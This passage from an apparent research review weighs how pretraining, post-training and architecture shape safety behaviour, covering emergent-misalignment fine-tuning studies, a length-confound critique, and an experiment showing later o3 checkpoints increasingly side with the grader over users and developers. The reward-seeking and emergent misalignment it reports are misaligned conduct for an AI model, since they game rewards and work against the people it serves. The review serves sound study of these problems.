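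For two large sets of questions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.30 between the scores of the original pretrained model and those of the misaligned model. The pretrained model's scores therefore account for roughly 9% of the variation between questions. Activity inside the model before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of that variation. Yet fine-tuning one model on different datasets produced different patterns of misalignment, so the starting model alone doesn't determine the result. Zhang and colleagues also found some misalignment after fine-tuning on the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions, though less than after the lowest-rated answers, which is why a control such as secure code is necessary.

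In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether some reported effects are as robust as they seem. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the opposite sequence. At first, 40 safe examples appeared to undo the misalignment, and more risky data did not seem to bring it back. This would have been a strong order effect, with the model becoming resistant to misalignment after one cycle.

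But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so the content of the advice was confounded with its length. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky data could misalign the model again. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, so their criticism applies mainly to claims about how quickly it appears and disappears. Their main experiment used one starting model and eight test questions, which is too few to tell how often length causes the same problem elsewhere.

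### Separating the reward from the intended goal

Confounding can also occur inside the training task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Because the coin and the direction never varied separately, researchers could not tell from success in training which one the agent had learned to follow.

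Reinforcement learning for language models has a similar problem. When the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that seeks a high score behaves like one that pursues the intended goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research's summary of the same study, describes how the team distinguished the two. They fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about what the grader rewards, which put the grader's preferences in conflict with those of users or developers, and measured how often the model did what each party wanted.

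The method was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. The design crosses training stage with an instilled belief. The term of interest is the interaction, which measures whether beliefs about the grader influence behaviour more later in training.

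This experiment holds the base model fixed, so it can't measure any effect of pretraining. It also follows a single run, and the trend could differ with another seed or set of tasks. The effect of stage combines everything that changed during training, including the model's general ability. Later versions could appear more reward-seeking only because they learned more from the synthetic documents, so comparing stages requires evidence that the documents changed each version's beliefs to a similar degree.

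### Where pretraining or post-training appears to dominate

| Study | Factors crossed | Main confounding or missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Planted in Pretraining* | Two base models, two instruction sets | Pretraining data with architecture and size |
| Harada and colleagues | Ten base models, ten datasets | Interaction with seed noise |
| Shang and colleagues | Two kinds of pretraining, before and after fine-tuning | Safety with general ability |
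| Sam and colleagues | Four starting points, three stages, two ways of generating answers | Timing with the amount of safety data |
| Plaut | Four starting models, five recipes | Training seed with the choice of tasks |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Twelve starting models, two kinds of code | Size with model family and architecture |
| Højmark and colleagues | Stage of training, instilled belief | No second run of reinforcement learning |

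The base model seems most important in the cognitive-bias experiment and the map of 757 models, where researchers compared base models that differed in many ways. The cognitive-bias team fine-tuned its models on general instructions that were not designed to change those biases, and the map still includes differences that existed between the models before fine-tuning. Post-training seems most important in Plaut's experiment and the medical version of the emergent-misalignment experiment, where the training data directly targeted the kind of behaviour being tested. The rankings therefore depend largely on the factor levels and response variables the researchers chose. A cognitive-bias experiment that included training against those biases might well have found post-training more important.

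The measured benefit of safety pretraining over standard pretraining also depends on when the models are tested. Before mathematics fine-tuning, safety post-training had already reduced the standard model's rate of harmful answers to 2.6%, so safety pretraining could lower it by only 2.4 points. After mathematics fine-tuning, the difference was 13.4 points. A developer who tests an assistant only before customers fine-tune it may therefore conclude that pretraining hardly matters, even though expecting such fine-tuning is a good reason to change the pretraining data.

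Although the experiments produced different rankings, the effect of post-training data repeatedly depended on the starting model. Insecure code affected DeepSeek-V3.1 far more than most other models, and the same instruction set helped some base models more than others. The evidence for this dependence is stronger than the evidence for any single percentage attributed to pretraining or post-training, because it comes from several model families and kinds of data. It is not known how much of the dependence reflects lasting differences between base models and how much reflects chance variation between pretraining runs.

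Architecture is the least studied of the three factors. Sam and colleagues used the same architecture in every model, so it could not contribute to the differences they found. In the emergent-misalignment experiment, both models with consistent effects were mixtures of experts, but they were also among the largest. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Rim and colleagues' earlier finding that small mixtures of experts are less vulnerable than dense models, and infer that size matters more than architecture. They could not test this because they had no dense model of similar size trained on the same data.

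Shang and colleagues come a little closer by repeating their teaching method on two Llama models. After mathematics fine-tuning, learning from SafeLM lowered the rate of harmful answers by 9.0 points in the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, 7.2 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 4.8 in an 8-billion-parameter one. The benefit might be smaller in the Llama models because of their size or architecture. But they also had different pretraining data and a different tokenizer, and the tokenizer required a modified teaching method, so the three results can't identify the cause.

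None of these experiments crosses architecture with both pretraining data and post-training. At the scale that Sam and colleagues used, comparing safety pretraining with standard pretraining on three seeds each would take six pretraining runs, or about 30,000 GPU-hours. Repeating this with a mixture-of-experts model that needs similar training compute would bring the total to about 60,000 GPU-hours, a little over a fifth of what SmolLM3's main pretraining run used. Researchers could then post-train each of the 12 base models with and without safety examples, and test the resulting models before and after further fine-tuning.
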